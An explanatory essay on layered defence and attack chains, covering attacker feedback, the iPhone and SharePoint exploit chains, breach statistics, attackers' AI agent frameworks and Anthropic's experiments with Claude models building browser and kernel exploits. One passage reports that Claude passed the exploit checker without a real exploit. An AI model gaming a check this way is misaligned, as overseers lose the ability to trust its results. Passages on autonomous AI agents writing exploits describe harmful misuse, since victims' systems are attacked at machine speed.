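C is the worst detector on its own but the best one to combine with A. The last column also depends on the mix of attacks, which attackers control, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out. If attackers learn that a company uses A and B and switch entirely to stolen passwords, the pair misses 25% of attacks instead of 13%, while A and C would miss 10%. Littlewood and Strigini complained that published tests often gave only an average over all attacks, which isn't enough to calculate these miss rates. Filters around an AI model may also all miss the same disguised request.

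They distinguished three ways of making layers fail differently. *Separation* means keeping layers away from common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply. *Forced diversity* means building them differently, hoping their flaws will differ. *Tailored diversity* means making each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others, as C is for A. Most of the security proposals they reviewed relied on separation or forced diversity. Tailoring seems the most useful against an attacker who can choose the mix, but it requires knowing which attacks each layer misses.

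Whether copies of a defence help depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's thirteen root name servers, which help computers find addresses. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server needs about thirteen times the effort of attacking one. An attacker who finds a back door in software that all the servers run needs hardly any extra effort. And if corrupting a single server is enough to corrupt the rest, each added server gives the attacker another way in.

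### Slices of cheese

The best-known picture of layered defence comes from the study of accidents. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compared the defences of a hospital or an aircraft to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and harm usually follows only if holes in many slices briefly line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traced how the picture developed over ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall.

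People who use the Swiss cheese model don't all take the same advice from it. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people, mostly in healthcare quality, who said they knew the model well. Asked how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole but only 32% chose adding a slice. The respondents were volunteers, but 32% is still surprisingly low for a model of defence in depth.

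The Swiss cheese model is more misleading when somebody is looking for the holes. As Perneger noted, it draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. Suppose each of three slices has an open hole in the right place 1% of the time, independently of the others. The holes then line up for about half a minute a year in total. A hazard that arrives at random is unlikely to coincide with that half-minute, but a program that checks continually can find it.

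An attacker may not need the holes to line up at the same time. The picture shows the hazard as an arrow passing through all the slices at once, but an intruder who gets through one slice can often stay there until a hole opens in the next.

### Passing one layer at a time

If the three layers that each let through 1 attempt in 100 are fully independent, an attack that must pass all three in a single try has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success. An attacker who can vary the attack after each failure, but learns only whether the whole attack worked, would need 1,000,000 tries on average.

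Now suppose the attacker can tell which layer stopped the attack and can reuse whatever got past the earlier ones. Getting past the first layer takes 100 tries on average. The attacker then repeats the successful part and varies only what follows, so the second and third layers take another 100 tries each, for a total of about 300.

Even when three layers with pass rates p₁, p₂ and p₃ are perfectly independent, feedback changes the average number of tries an attacker needs from 1/(p₁ × p₂ × p₃) to 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃. If each pass rate is 1%, adding a fourth similar layer raises the average from 1,000,000 to 100,000,000 without feedback, but only from 300 to 400 with it.

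This happened with Wi-Fi Protected Setup, a way of joining a wireless network by entering an eight-digit PIN. CERT/CC's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) warned that the design let an attacker know when the first four digits were correct. The SANS Internet Storm Center calculated that this cut the maximum number of tries from 100 million to 11,000, with 10,000 for the first half and 1,000 for the second. The second half needs only 1,000 because the last digit is calculated from the other seven. Even without the feedback, that would have left only 10 million PINs to try, so the feedback reduced the maximum by a factor of about 900.

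Attackers get feedback in several ways, and some are much easier to remove than others:

- A login page may answer "unknown user" to some names and "wrong password" to others. Giving the same answer to both removes the clue, though it also leaves honest users guessing.
- The time a system takes to reply can give away how far an attempt got. TENEX, an early time-sharing system, leaked passwords one character at a time in this way, according to Openwall, a computer security project. For eight lowercase letters, that would reduce about 209 billion possibilities to 208. Making the reply take equally long whatever the mistake removes the leak.
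- An attacker may buy or download the same product and test attacks on it at home. Defenders can do little about this except use settings and secrets that differ from one installation to another.
- An intruder who controls one machine can use it to make repeated attempts on the next layer. Rebuilding the machine removes this position. But if the flaw is still there, the intruder can return with the same exploit and has lost very little.

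An attacker's ability to reuse what worked is as important as knowing what worked. If the defender changes the password or fixes the flaw the attacker used after every failed attack, the attacker has to get through the earlier layers again and is back to needing about a million tries. Few defenders can do this every time.

### Two hundred chains

Now suppose the attacker has 200 chains to try instead of one, each with a 1% chance of working, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one works is about 87%.

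Shared links change the result. Suppose all 200 chains go through the same login, each chain then has its own second step, and the attacker has a 10% chance of defeating the login and a 10% chance of defeating each second step. Each chain still works 1% of the time. But if the login holds, every chain fails, so the attacker's overall chance can't exceed 10%. It is close to 10%, because an attacker who gets past the login will almost certainly get through at least one of the 200 steps behind it.

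In both cases, two chains work on average. If the chains are independent, the attacker usually has at least one that works. With the shared login, the attacker has about twenty working chains one time in ten and none otherwise. A common cause of failure therefore helps the defender when it connects separate chains, although it hurts the defender when it connects the layers within a chain.

Money is therefore better spent on the login than on the other steps. Halving the chance of defeating the login halves the overall chance, from 10% to 5%, while halving the chance at every one of the other 200 steps leaves it at almost exactly 10%. This assumes that the attacker gets only one chance at the login. If the attacker can keep trying new methods there, the overall chance will eventually rise above 10%.

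### One attacker against a testing team

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used a different calculation to argue that attackers have the advantage. He imagined a large product with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours to find on average. Paddy wants to break into a British Army computer and can test for 1,000 hours a year, while Brian, who has to stop him, has 10,000,000 hours.

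Anderson wrote that after a year Paddy finds one bug and Brian finds 100,000, with a 10% chance that Brian's include Paddy's. Paddy's figure is right, since a million bugs that each take a billion hours to find on average give one bug per 1,000 hours. But at that rate Brian finds about 10,000 bugs, and his chance of having found Paddy's is 1%. Brian would need ten times as many hours to get Anderson's printed results. The error makes Anderson's argument look weaker than it is. Anderson also wrote that Brian will find the bug after ten years, but on the stated figures Brian's chance by then is below 10%, and he would need about 69 years to reach 50%.

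Paddy wins because bugs are so plentiful that two testers rarely find the same one. Anderson considered three things that might prevent this. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 helpers, but their combined effort is still far less than Brian's. If many bugs have the same cause, a single change, such as a new compiler, may remove them all. Designers could also make the part of the system that security depends on small enough for testers to find its bugs. With ten bugs there instead of a million, Paddy would need 100,000 years on average to find one. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this soon, because a small core would make work harder for the developers they wanted to attract.

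Layers by themselves help less than one might expect. If an attacker needs about a year to find a bug in one layer, he needs about three years to find a bug in each of three equally buggy layers, provided he can test them separately on his own computer.

The model also gives a less gloomy result that depends on the amount of testing. Suppose testing becomes cheaper and both sides do proportionally more of it, so that Brian still has 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy:

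| Testing by both sides, compared with Anderson's figures | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Chance that Brian finds any given bug | Paddy's bugs that Brian misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 500 times | 500 | 99.3% | 3.4 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

More testing helps Paddy at first, then sharply reduces his chances as Brian finds nearly all the bugs. But the last row assumes that someone fixes nearly a million bugs and that the army installs every fix. Anderson joked that Microsoft would have started ignoring Brian's reports long before that.

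### The price of a failed try

Paddy spends hours testing, but he risks nothing, because nobody can see what he does on his own computer. Eventually he has to use what he found against the army's computer, where someone may be watching. A failed attempt there may have much worse consequences for him than lost time.

Suppose an attacker facing the three layers has full feedback and keeps everything that works, but the defender detects a proportion d of failed tries, and detecting one permanently ends the attack. With a success rate p per try, the attacker's chance of passing a layer before being detected is p / (p + (1 − p) × d). If the defender detects 1 failed try in 100, the attacker has about a 50% chance at each layer and a 13% chance of passing all three. If the defender detects 1 in 10, these chances fall to about 9% and 1 in 1,300. Without detection, the same attacker would be certain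 to succeed eventually, taking about 300 tries on average.

Detection makes the layers' protection multiply again because the attacker has to get past each one in turn without being caught. Even weak detection can do this. In the last case, the defender misses nine out of ten failed tries. The simplest version is a lockout after repeated wrong PINs, but CERT/CC noted that many of the Wi-Fi routers had no proper lockout, which made the 11,000 tries much more practical.

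The calculation assumes that the attack ends when the defender notices it. An attacker who can come back from a new address or with a new account loses only one campaign, and with a 1 in 1,300 chance of success each time, would need about 1,300 campaigns on average. That is impractical if each campaign requires a new stolen identity, but it might take only an afternoon if a program can open accounts for free.

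## What records of breaches and exploited software show

Most of what outsiders know about real chains comes from companies that investigate break-ins or repair software afterwards. These companies see only the attacks that somebody notices, and many of them sell security products. Still, their records show a few chains from start to finish and give a rough idea of how often attackers need a long one.

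### Four weaknesses in an iPhone

In 2023, researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found spyware on their own iPhones, in a campaign they named Operation Triangulation. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) described the whole chain at a conference in Hamburg that December and called it the most sophisticated they had ever seen. It began with an iMessage attachment that the phone processed without showing its owner anything, so the attack didn't depend on the owner making a mistake. The attackers used four zero-days, listed below by CVE number, the standard catalogue number for a publicly known flaw.

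| Weakness | Where it was | What it got the attackers past |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-41990 | An undocumented instruction in Apple's font software | The barrier between receiving a message and running a stranger's code |
| CVE-2023-32434 | The kernel's handling of requests for memory | The separation between one program and the rest of the phone's memory |
| CVE-2023-38606 | Hardware registers that Apple's own software doesn't seem to use | A hardware protection for the most sensitive parts of the kernel's memory |
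| CVE-2023-32435 | The Safari browser | The barrier between viewing a web page and running a stranger's code |

The font instruction dated from the early 1990s. Exploiting it let the attackers run a program of about 11,000 lines, which used the kernel flaw to read and change all the phone's physical memory. On recent iPhones even this doesn't give full control, because of the extra hardware protection. The attackers bypassed that protection by writing to the unused registers. Larin and colleagues found no mention of these registers in Apple's firmware or public source code, and could not explain how the attackers knew about them.

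Two other steps have no CVE number in this account. The attackers used a debugging feature in Apple's JavaScript software, and on newer phones they also got past a check that should catch tampered memory addresses. A defender with only a list of CVEs would have missed both steps.

Of the four zero-days, the Safari flaw mattered least. The font, kernel and hardware flaws had already given the attackers control of the phone, and they could have installed their spyware at once. Instead they erased their traces, opened an invisible Safari window and loaded a web page that checked whether they had the right victim. After that check, they broke in again through Safari, using the same kernel and hardware flaws a second time. Fixing only the Safari flaw would have forced them to rearrange the attack, but they would still have controlled the phone. Fixing any one of the other three flaws would have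 stopped this chain on a recent iPhone.

The attackers had also written two kernel exploits that shared very little code. A defender who could recognise one could easily have missed the other, but fixing the kernel flaw disabled both.

Larin and colleagues seem too harsh in concluding that advanced hardware protections are "useless" against a sophisticated attacker as long as other hardware features can bypass them. The protection forced the attackers to find an undocumented feature in addition to everything else they needed, and it gave Apple one more place to break the chain. Apple broke it by adding the registers' addresses to a list that the kernel checks before giving a program access to them.

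### Two fixes and two variants

Breaking a chain is only that simple if the repair works. Many organisations store and share documents with Microsoft's SharePoint, and some run it on their own servers. A chain known as ToolShell gave strangers control of those servers in 2025, after Microsoft had released fixes for both of its links:

- In May, a researcher at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin broke into a SharePoint server by combining two flaws. CVE-2025-49706 got him past the login, and CVE-2025-49704 let him run his own code.
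- In July, Microsoft fixed the chain in its regular monthly updates, as The Hacker News (2025) reported.
- On 19 July, Microsoft warned that attackers were breaking into SharePoint servers. In the first version of the warning, which survives in GCVE's *Microsoft Sharepoint* (2025), a database entry, the company blamed a variant of CVE-2025-49706. It numbered the variant CVE-2025-53770 and told customers that no patch was available yet.
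- On 20 July, Microsoft added another new flaw, CVE-2025-53771. The revision log in Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) lists separate updates for different editions of the software, with SharePoint 2016 after SharePoint 2019.

Microsoft soon changed its description of the attacks, attributing them to flaws that the July updates had "partially addressed". The security company DefenseStorm copied this version on 21 July in *SharePoint Vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025). According to The Hacker News, Microsoft said the new updates had "more robust protections" than the old ones.

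Either fix would have broken the chain if it had been complete, but attackers found a way around both. Microsoft had made the two fixes for the same product in response to the same demonstration, so they were not independent safeguards.

It is less clear how much damage the incomplete fixes did. Microsoft first called CVE-2025-53770 a variant of the login flaw and later paired it with the code-running flaw. Asked about this by The Hacker News, a spokesperson said the company was prioritising updates while correcting any inaccuracies. Microsoft's post of 22 July, which a security feed reproduced as Redgem's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), describes attacks on the original pair of flaws, so some victims may not have installed the July updates. ToolShell is good evidence that attackers can get round a patch for a known chain, but it doesn't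 show how many victims had installed that patch.

Customers who used SharePoint Online, which Microsoft runs itself, were not exposed to any of the four flaws.

### Scores for one flaw at a time

Neowin's *Microsoft releases detailed patch guidance for every SharePoint server remote vulnerability* lists CVE-2025-53771 with a Medium score of 6.3 out of 10, while Redgem's entry for the post about all four flaws has a Critical score of 9.8.

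These scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. An analyst who scores a single flaw considers how hard it is to use and how much harm it does by itself. A flaw that only gets an attacker past a login scores lower because it does limited harm, and one that works only for someone with an account scores lower because the attacker has to get the account first. An attacker who chains the two can use the first flaw to get the access that the second requires, then use the second to do more harm than the first allows.

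Suppose one flaw lets a stranger on the internet do limited damage if a user clicks a link, and another lets anyone with an ordinary account on the machine take it over completely. The flaws score 6.3 and 7.8 under CVSS 3.1. Used together, they let the stranger take over the machine if the user clicks, and the combination scores 8.8.

The CVSS user guide allows for this kind of combined score. The analyst takes the difficulty of the attack from the flaw that starts it and the harm from the flaw that ends it, and lists the flaws involved. But this is advice for analysts, not a formal part of the scoring system. It also helps only with chains that somebody has already noticed. A company with 1,000 open flaws has 499,500 possible pairs, too many for analysts to score each one.

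The low score probably did little harm in ToolShell, because the same emergency updates fixed both new flaws. Such a score would matter more if the two flaws were in different products and the team responsible for the one rated Medium left it until last.

Many organisations never finish repairing the flaws on their lists. The United States government keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), organisations fully repaired only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to finish a repair rose from 32 days to 43, while the median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to repair. A catalogue like this partly avoids the problem with scores, since a minor flaw can be added if attackers use it in a chain, but only after an attack has happened.

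### Ninety zero-days

Google's threat intelligence group counts the zero-days that attackers are known to have used each year. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These figures count flaws rather than attacks, so 90 could mean 90 attacks that each needed one zero-day, or 30 chains of three.

Chains affect the zero-day counts for phones. The number of zero-days in mobile operating systems fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute the increase partly to chains with three or more flaws. They also note that researchers recovered more complete chains in 2025, whereas in earlier years they sometimes found only one flaw or part of a chain. Some of the increase may therefore come from better investigation.

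One chain they describe resembles the browser example from the beginning, with an extra step. The attackers used a flaw in Chrome's renderer, then one in a graphics library that let them run code in another of Chrome's processes, and then one in the graphics driver. All the browser sandbox escapes that researchers found in 2025 went through the operating system or the hardware underneath, rather than through a general flaw in the sandbox.

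Browsers made up less than 10% of the zero-days counted in 2025, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser defences are working, but also think attackers have become better at hiding. The count includes only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed, so it can't separate these two explanations.

Long chains are expensive to build, but attackers can share the cost, which weakens the advantage that Hutchins and colleagues hoped the expense would give defenders. A company that sells surveillance tools can build one chain and sell its use to many customers, who don't have to find any flaws themselves. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to such companies than to traditional state espionage groups.

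Business software, by contrast, accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days, a record, and about half of those were in security and networking products. Many of the flaws were basic, such as failing to check what a user types in. Charrier and colleagues expect attacks on businesses to keep growing because a breach needs "only a single point of failure".

Many of these products are supposed to be layers of defence. A device that guards the edge of a network must be reachable from the internet, and it often has extensive rights inside the network. If it has a serious flaw, installing it may have given attackers a shorter route in than they had before. Most such devices also can't run the monitoring software that companies install on their laptops and servers. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in edge devices and think the true number is probably higher, because break-ins there are hard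 to notice.

### Getting by without another exploit

A count of zero-days leaves out attacks on flaws that already have a patch, as well as intruders who log in without exploiting a flaw. Verizon's report covers both. It draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, with data from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, insurers and police forces. The breaches are not a random sample, since they include only cases that contributors knew about and chose to share.

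In 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, attackers first got in by exploiting a flaw, and in 13% they used stolen credentials. Exploits had overtaken credentials as the most common way in. These percentages cover only the first step, and an intruder who begins with an exploit may well use passwords for the rest of the chain.

Verizon looked at what intruders did after getting in, using a smaller set of incidents with more detailed records. Only 9% involved exploiting a flaw to gain more privileges. The figure was 20% in published threat intelligence reports, which may give more space to unusual attacks. Verizon also states that 83% of incidents did not involve such an exploit, although its own 9% would leave 91%. Fruge (2026) repeats the 83% in *The 2026 Verizon DBIR Stopped Asking How Attackers Get in* without noting the discrepancy. Either number supports the conclusion that most intruders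 already inside don't need another exploit to gain privileges.

Attackers copied credentials out of a Windows computer's memory in 20% of the incidents, making this one of the most common techniques. Lambert's 2015 example relied on the same kind of theft.

Verizon also reports on attack graphs of real organisations. In 16% of them, an intruder with an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of being able to take over an important administrator's account or system. Organisations that have their attack paths mapped may be more worried or more careful than most. The graphs show what an intruder could do, presumably with a complete map and no alarms.

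Fruge works for XM Cyber, which sells software for finding such routes. He argues that many routes share a "choke point", such as an account with too many permissions, and that fixing it can close dozens of routes at once. This is the same idea as the minimum cut. His claim is plausible because a common problem in Verizon's graphs is powerful administrators logging in to ordinary computers, and a single rule against this would remove many lines. But Fruge doesn't say how many weaknesses lie at choke points or how many lead nowhere, so his post doesn't show how small a typical cut is.

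He also contrasts patches, which help against only about 10% of the techniques for gaining privileges in a standard catalogue, with restrictions on permissions, which help against 65%. These percentages don't measure how often attackers use each technique, and one technique can count under several kinds of defence. Verizon itself points out that patching matters more for keeping intruders out in the first place.

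At the median organisation in Verizon's data, about 4% of accounts used a password that had already leaked, and about 6% shared a password with another account. In a company with 1,000 accounts, an attacker would have about 40 leaked passwords to try. Locking an account after too many wrong passwords would limit the guessing, but 97% of the devices in Verizon's data allowed more wrong attempts than recommended. Some of those devices probably do lock accounts eventually.

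Security companies often give much higher numbers for this sort of problem. In Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), identity weaknesses played a "material role" in almost 90% of the company's investigations. This figure isn't comparable with Verizon's 13%. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these weaknesses and investigates only the cases that clients bring to it, and "material role" could cover anything from the first stolen password to a badly configured account that slightly helped the intruder.

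The number of chains matters less when an intruder has a working administrator's password, because the intruder may need only one login to reach the goal. Closing every other chain would not stop that login, but changing the password would. For breaches of this kind, blocking one weakness is the right approach, and the defender's main difficulty is knowing which password has leaked.

Short routes are common in the records partly because attackers prefer them. Charrier and colleagues found that attackers on phones sometimes turned to longer chains because simpler attacks had stopped working. In other cases they settled for less access, such as control of a single app, which they could get with one flaw. The records therefore probably understate how many long chains exist in ordinary company networks, since few attackers there have had a reason to look for them. We also can't tell from the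 records how quickly those attackers would find longer routes if companies closed the short ones.

### Agents in live intrusions

Searching for longer routes takes time and skill, and attackers have started to hand some of this work to AI systems. In November 2026, Google reported that criminals and suspected state spies were using *multi-agent frameworks* in real intrusions. These are programs that divide a job among several AI agents. Most of the frameworks Google named, including ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI, are free tools for testing an organisation's security by attacking it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, frameworks like ARTEX can plan and carry out steps from scanning a target to stealing from it.

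Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes Google as writing that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with stolen credentials and unpatched systems as examples. However, the speed and scale had changed. The frameworks find simple flaws and adjust their next attempt based on the target's response, which a program can do much faster than a person. This is evidence that AI agents help attackers use short, familiar chains against more targets. Laboratory experiments are needed to test whether agents can assemble something like Operation Triangulation.

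The same frameworks are fairly easy to notice. They "trade stealth for velocity", Google's analysts wrote, leaving traffic and traces in code that defenders can recognise. If defenders respond to what they detect, attackers could lose much of the advantage of speed. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier.

Google's analysts found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a framework connected to several language models. The framework compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, identified the flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Google called this the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without a human involved. As recently as September, Google had not seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are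 giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

The evidence shows that exploit_agent ran the step from patch to exploit automatically. The server held data stolen from victims, so the project was more than a paper experiment, though a comment in a configuration file described it as a pilot. Kumari, in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, adds that the server had scripts for exploring a victim's internal network and keeping access to it. Those scripts are weaker evidence than seeing an agent carry out these later steps by itself.

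In an earlier case, the attacker didn't need a new exploit. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who had broken into a company's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other organisations' credentials in under six hours. The AI agents did the scanning, fixed problems as they came up and kept changing the internet addresses they used. The traffic came from the first victim's legitimate addresses, so one break-in helped the attacker start many others. Each stolen credential could then let someone into a system without having to find a flaw in it.

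Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. The count doesn't show who or what found the flaws, though the timing suggests AI may have contributed. Exploit_agent would not explain the increase, because it starts from a published patch, and the flaws it attacks are no longer zero-days. AI has also produced many exploits that don't work. Hundreds appeared online after patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP were released on 21 October, and defenders had to check each one.

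A program like exploit_agent mainly shortens the time defenders can safely wait before installing a patch. Verizon found that in 2025 the median time to finish a repair was 43 days, even for flaws that attackers were already exploiting. An attacker who can turn a patch into an exploit automatically has most of those 43 days to use it. Publishing a fix closes the chain for customers who install it at once, but it also shows attackers where to find the flaw in everybody else's systems.

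## Experiments on whether AI systems can assemble chains

A layer such as a browser's sandbox forces an attacker to find another flaw and then do the slow, skilled work of exploiting it with only the access gained from the previous exploit. An AI system that does the exploitation cheaply removes much of the protection that this difficulty provides, but it still can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. Most of the published experiments come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests such models.

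### Firefox without its sandbox

In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up test of whether the model could exploit the flaws it had found. To succeed, the model had to read and write a file on the target machine, which a web page should never be able to do.

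Claude produced a working exploit in two of several hundred tries, which cost about $4,000. Both exploits worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox, so Claude had built only the first half of a browser chain, against a weakened target. In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) put the number of tries at about 350 and wrote that Claude was not yet producing chains that escape the sandbox. They also had to keep tightening the program that checked for success, because Claude found ways to pass the check without a real exploit.

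Finding a flaw cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one, so Ben Asher and colleagues thought defenders had the advantage for the time being, but they doubted it would last. A month later, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better at exploitation and that it did not release to the public. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the Firefox experiment with this model, which produced a working exploit 181 times. That is a count of successful tries, not of different flaws. The target was still the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, so the increase from 2 to 181 concerns only the first half of the chain.

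The evidence that Mythos Preview could join flaws comes from separate cases. In one, it combined four flaws in a web browser to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they have "nearly a dozen examples" of the model joining two to four flaws in the Linux kernel. Some of these chains let a user with no special rights take over the whole machine.

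A smaller case shows why such combinations are easy to miss. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had two mistakes in its networking code. One was a missing check that was normally harmless. The other could do harm only under a condition that looked impossible. The missing check made that condition possible, so a stranger could use the two mistakes together to crash the machine. A reviewer who assessed them separately would probably have given both a low priority. Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw during a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total.

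In one case, it found a flaw that might serve as a link in a chain but couldn't turn it into a working exploit. The flaw was in a program that keeps different customers' virtual computers separate on one physical machine.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because over 99% of the flaws still had no patch. Carlini and colleagues instead published *hashes* of some of their reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it changes if the document is changed. When Anthropic releases one of these reports, readers can use its hash to confirm that it existed in April, but they still have to test whether its exploit works.

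### From a flaw to an exploit

Case studies chosen by a model's developer may leave out the failures. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench, which tests every model on the same 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has to build an exploit. A program then checks for 16 separate capabilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes in V8's process (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*).

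Between those two ends, V8 has a small sandbox inside the renderer, which walls off the memory that holds a web page's objects. Every model tested could at least reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made progress inside this inner sandbox, and only Mythos Preview reliably got out of it. Mythos Preview gained full control of the process with 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other model on the scoreboard to do so succeeded with 2, helped by privately built software around it. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and Lee and Brumley checked the results.

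Full control here means control of something like one browser tab. ExploitBench is good evidence that an inner layer no longer delays a strong model for long, but it doesn't test a complete browser chain because it leaves out the outer sandbox.

One of the exploits also worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits for the same flaw depended on luck. Reliability is especially valuable when a failed attempt might alert the defender. Lee had once discussed the approach it used with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

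ExploitGym, a larger test with 898 patched flaws, gave each model two hours per flaw, with several protections switched off. Mythos Preview broke in through the intended flaw on 157 tasks. It captured the target's secret by some other route on another 69. In almost a third of its successes, then, fixing the intended flaw would not have stopped it.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly a model could turn a published patch into an exploit. Mythos Preview built exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight within about 12 hours. The researchers again tested the JavaScript engine alone. Mozilla publishes its source code as it changes, and the fixes for these flaws reached users a median of 19 days after appearing there. The researchers used older patches, so they inferred that attackers would have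 this head start rather than testing it on a real release.

Xiao and colleagues also tested 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. The model had no source code and started with an ordinary user's rights. It gained complete control of the machine with 8 of the flaws, at a cost of about $2,000 each on average. Microsoft had rated one of those 8 "Exploitation Unlikely". The researchers call these exploits chains because each has several stages that get around different protections. But each exploit starts from a single flaw, so patching that flaw stops all the stages.

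Results from a weaker model in the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.8, show that joining the stages is a skill in itself. In several tries, the model located the kernel's data and gained the ability to read and change it. It had most of the parts it needed to take over the machine but couldn't combine them.

### Five attacks in October

On 27 October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks built by an unreleased research model. The Hacker News's *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) lists what each one did and needed:

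| Target | Boundary the attack crossed | What the attacker needed | Flaws used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | From a web page to the computer outside the browser | One visit to a web page | Four |
| Safari | From one website to a visitor's data on other websites | One visit to a web page | Several |
| Android | From a locked screen to the photos on the phone | The phone itself and a USB connection | Several |
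| Windows | None (the attack crashed a server) | A server that accepts a recent type of web request | One |
| Linux | From the network to full control of a server | A server that accepts a less common type of connection | One, used twice |

In March, Claude could attack Firefox only with its sandbox removed. The Chrome attack goes furthest beyond that result. The first flaw gave the attacker a foothold in V8, and the second got past V8's inner sandbox and took control of the renderer. The third revealed the memory layout of the more powerful browser process, and the fourth let the attacker run code in that process, outside the sandbox. On a Mac with an ordinary copy of Chrome, the attack opened the Calculator app seconds after the page loaded.

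The Safari attack apparently didn't need to leave the browser. It targeted information such as cookies and browsing history, which the browser already holds. A sandbox around the browser does little to protect data inside it.

The Windows attack used one flaw, not a chain. Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi* says that the flaw let the attacker crash the server but not gain data or control. The Italian site also describes the Linux attack as one flaw used twice, first to learn how the kernel had arranged its memory and then to take control. Kumari, in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, writes less precisely that the Linux flaw was combined with other weaknesses. If the Linux attack used only one flaw, then only three of the five attacks combined different flaws.

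In the Linux case, according to IT-Administrator's *KI baut Zero-Click-Exploit für den Linux-Kernel*, a failed attempt only broke the connection and left the server running, so the attacker could try again as often as necessary. In the demonstration, the first stage took 48 minutes and the second took five. Nobody was watching the connections, but a defender who noticed 48 minutes of broken ones might have had time to block them.

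Outsiders can confirm that most of the patches exist. Google's release notes credit an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude" for some of the Chrome fixes, and Apple also credits Anthropic and Claude. But The Hacker News found no public record of the Android fix, and the public record of the Windows flaw doesn't say who found it. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) points out that this record also places the flaw in a different part of Windows from the one Anthropic named.

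Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much of the work the model did by itself. The company says the model needed little human involvement after the first prompt, but does not describe what people did at each stage. It also sells these models to security teams, which gives it a reason to present them as capable. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026), a September report from the French security company Quarkslab, gives some independent support. It describes an AI workflow that found flaws in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. An attacker could chain these flaws to run code on another machine. A human researcher guided the process and checked its findings.

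### 273 pairs

The Chrome work found far more flaws than the four in the demonstration. Anthropic reported 62 that received CVE numbers, and Google had fixed all of them by version 156. According to Kumari, 21 of them could help an attacker take control of the renderer, and 13 could let an attacker escape the sandbox. If every renderer flaw worked with every sandbox escape, there would be 21 × 13 = 273 usable pairs.

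Fixing all 13 escapes would break every pair, while fixing 13 of the renderer flaws instead would leave 8 × 13 = 104 pairs. A defender who fixed only 12 of the escapes would still leave 21 pairs, all using the remaining escape.

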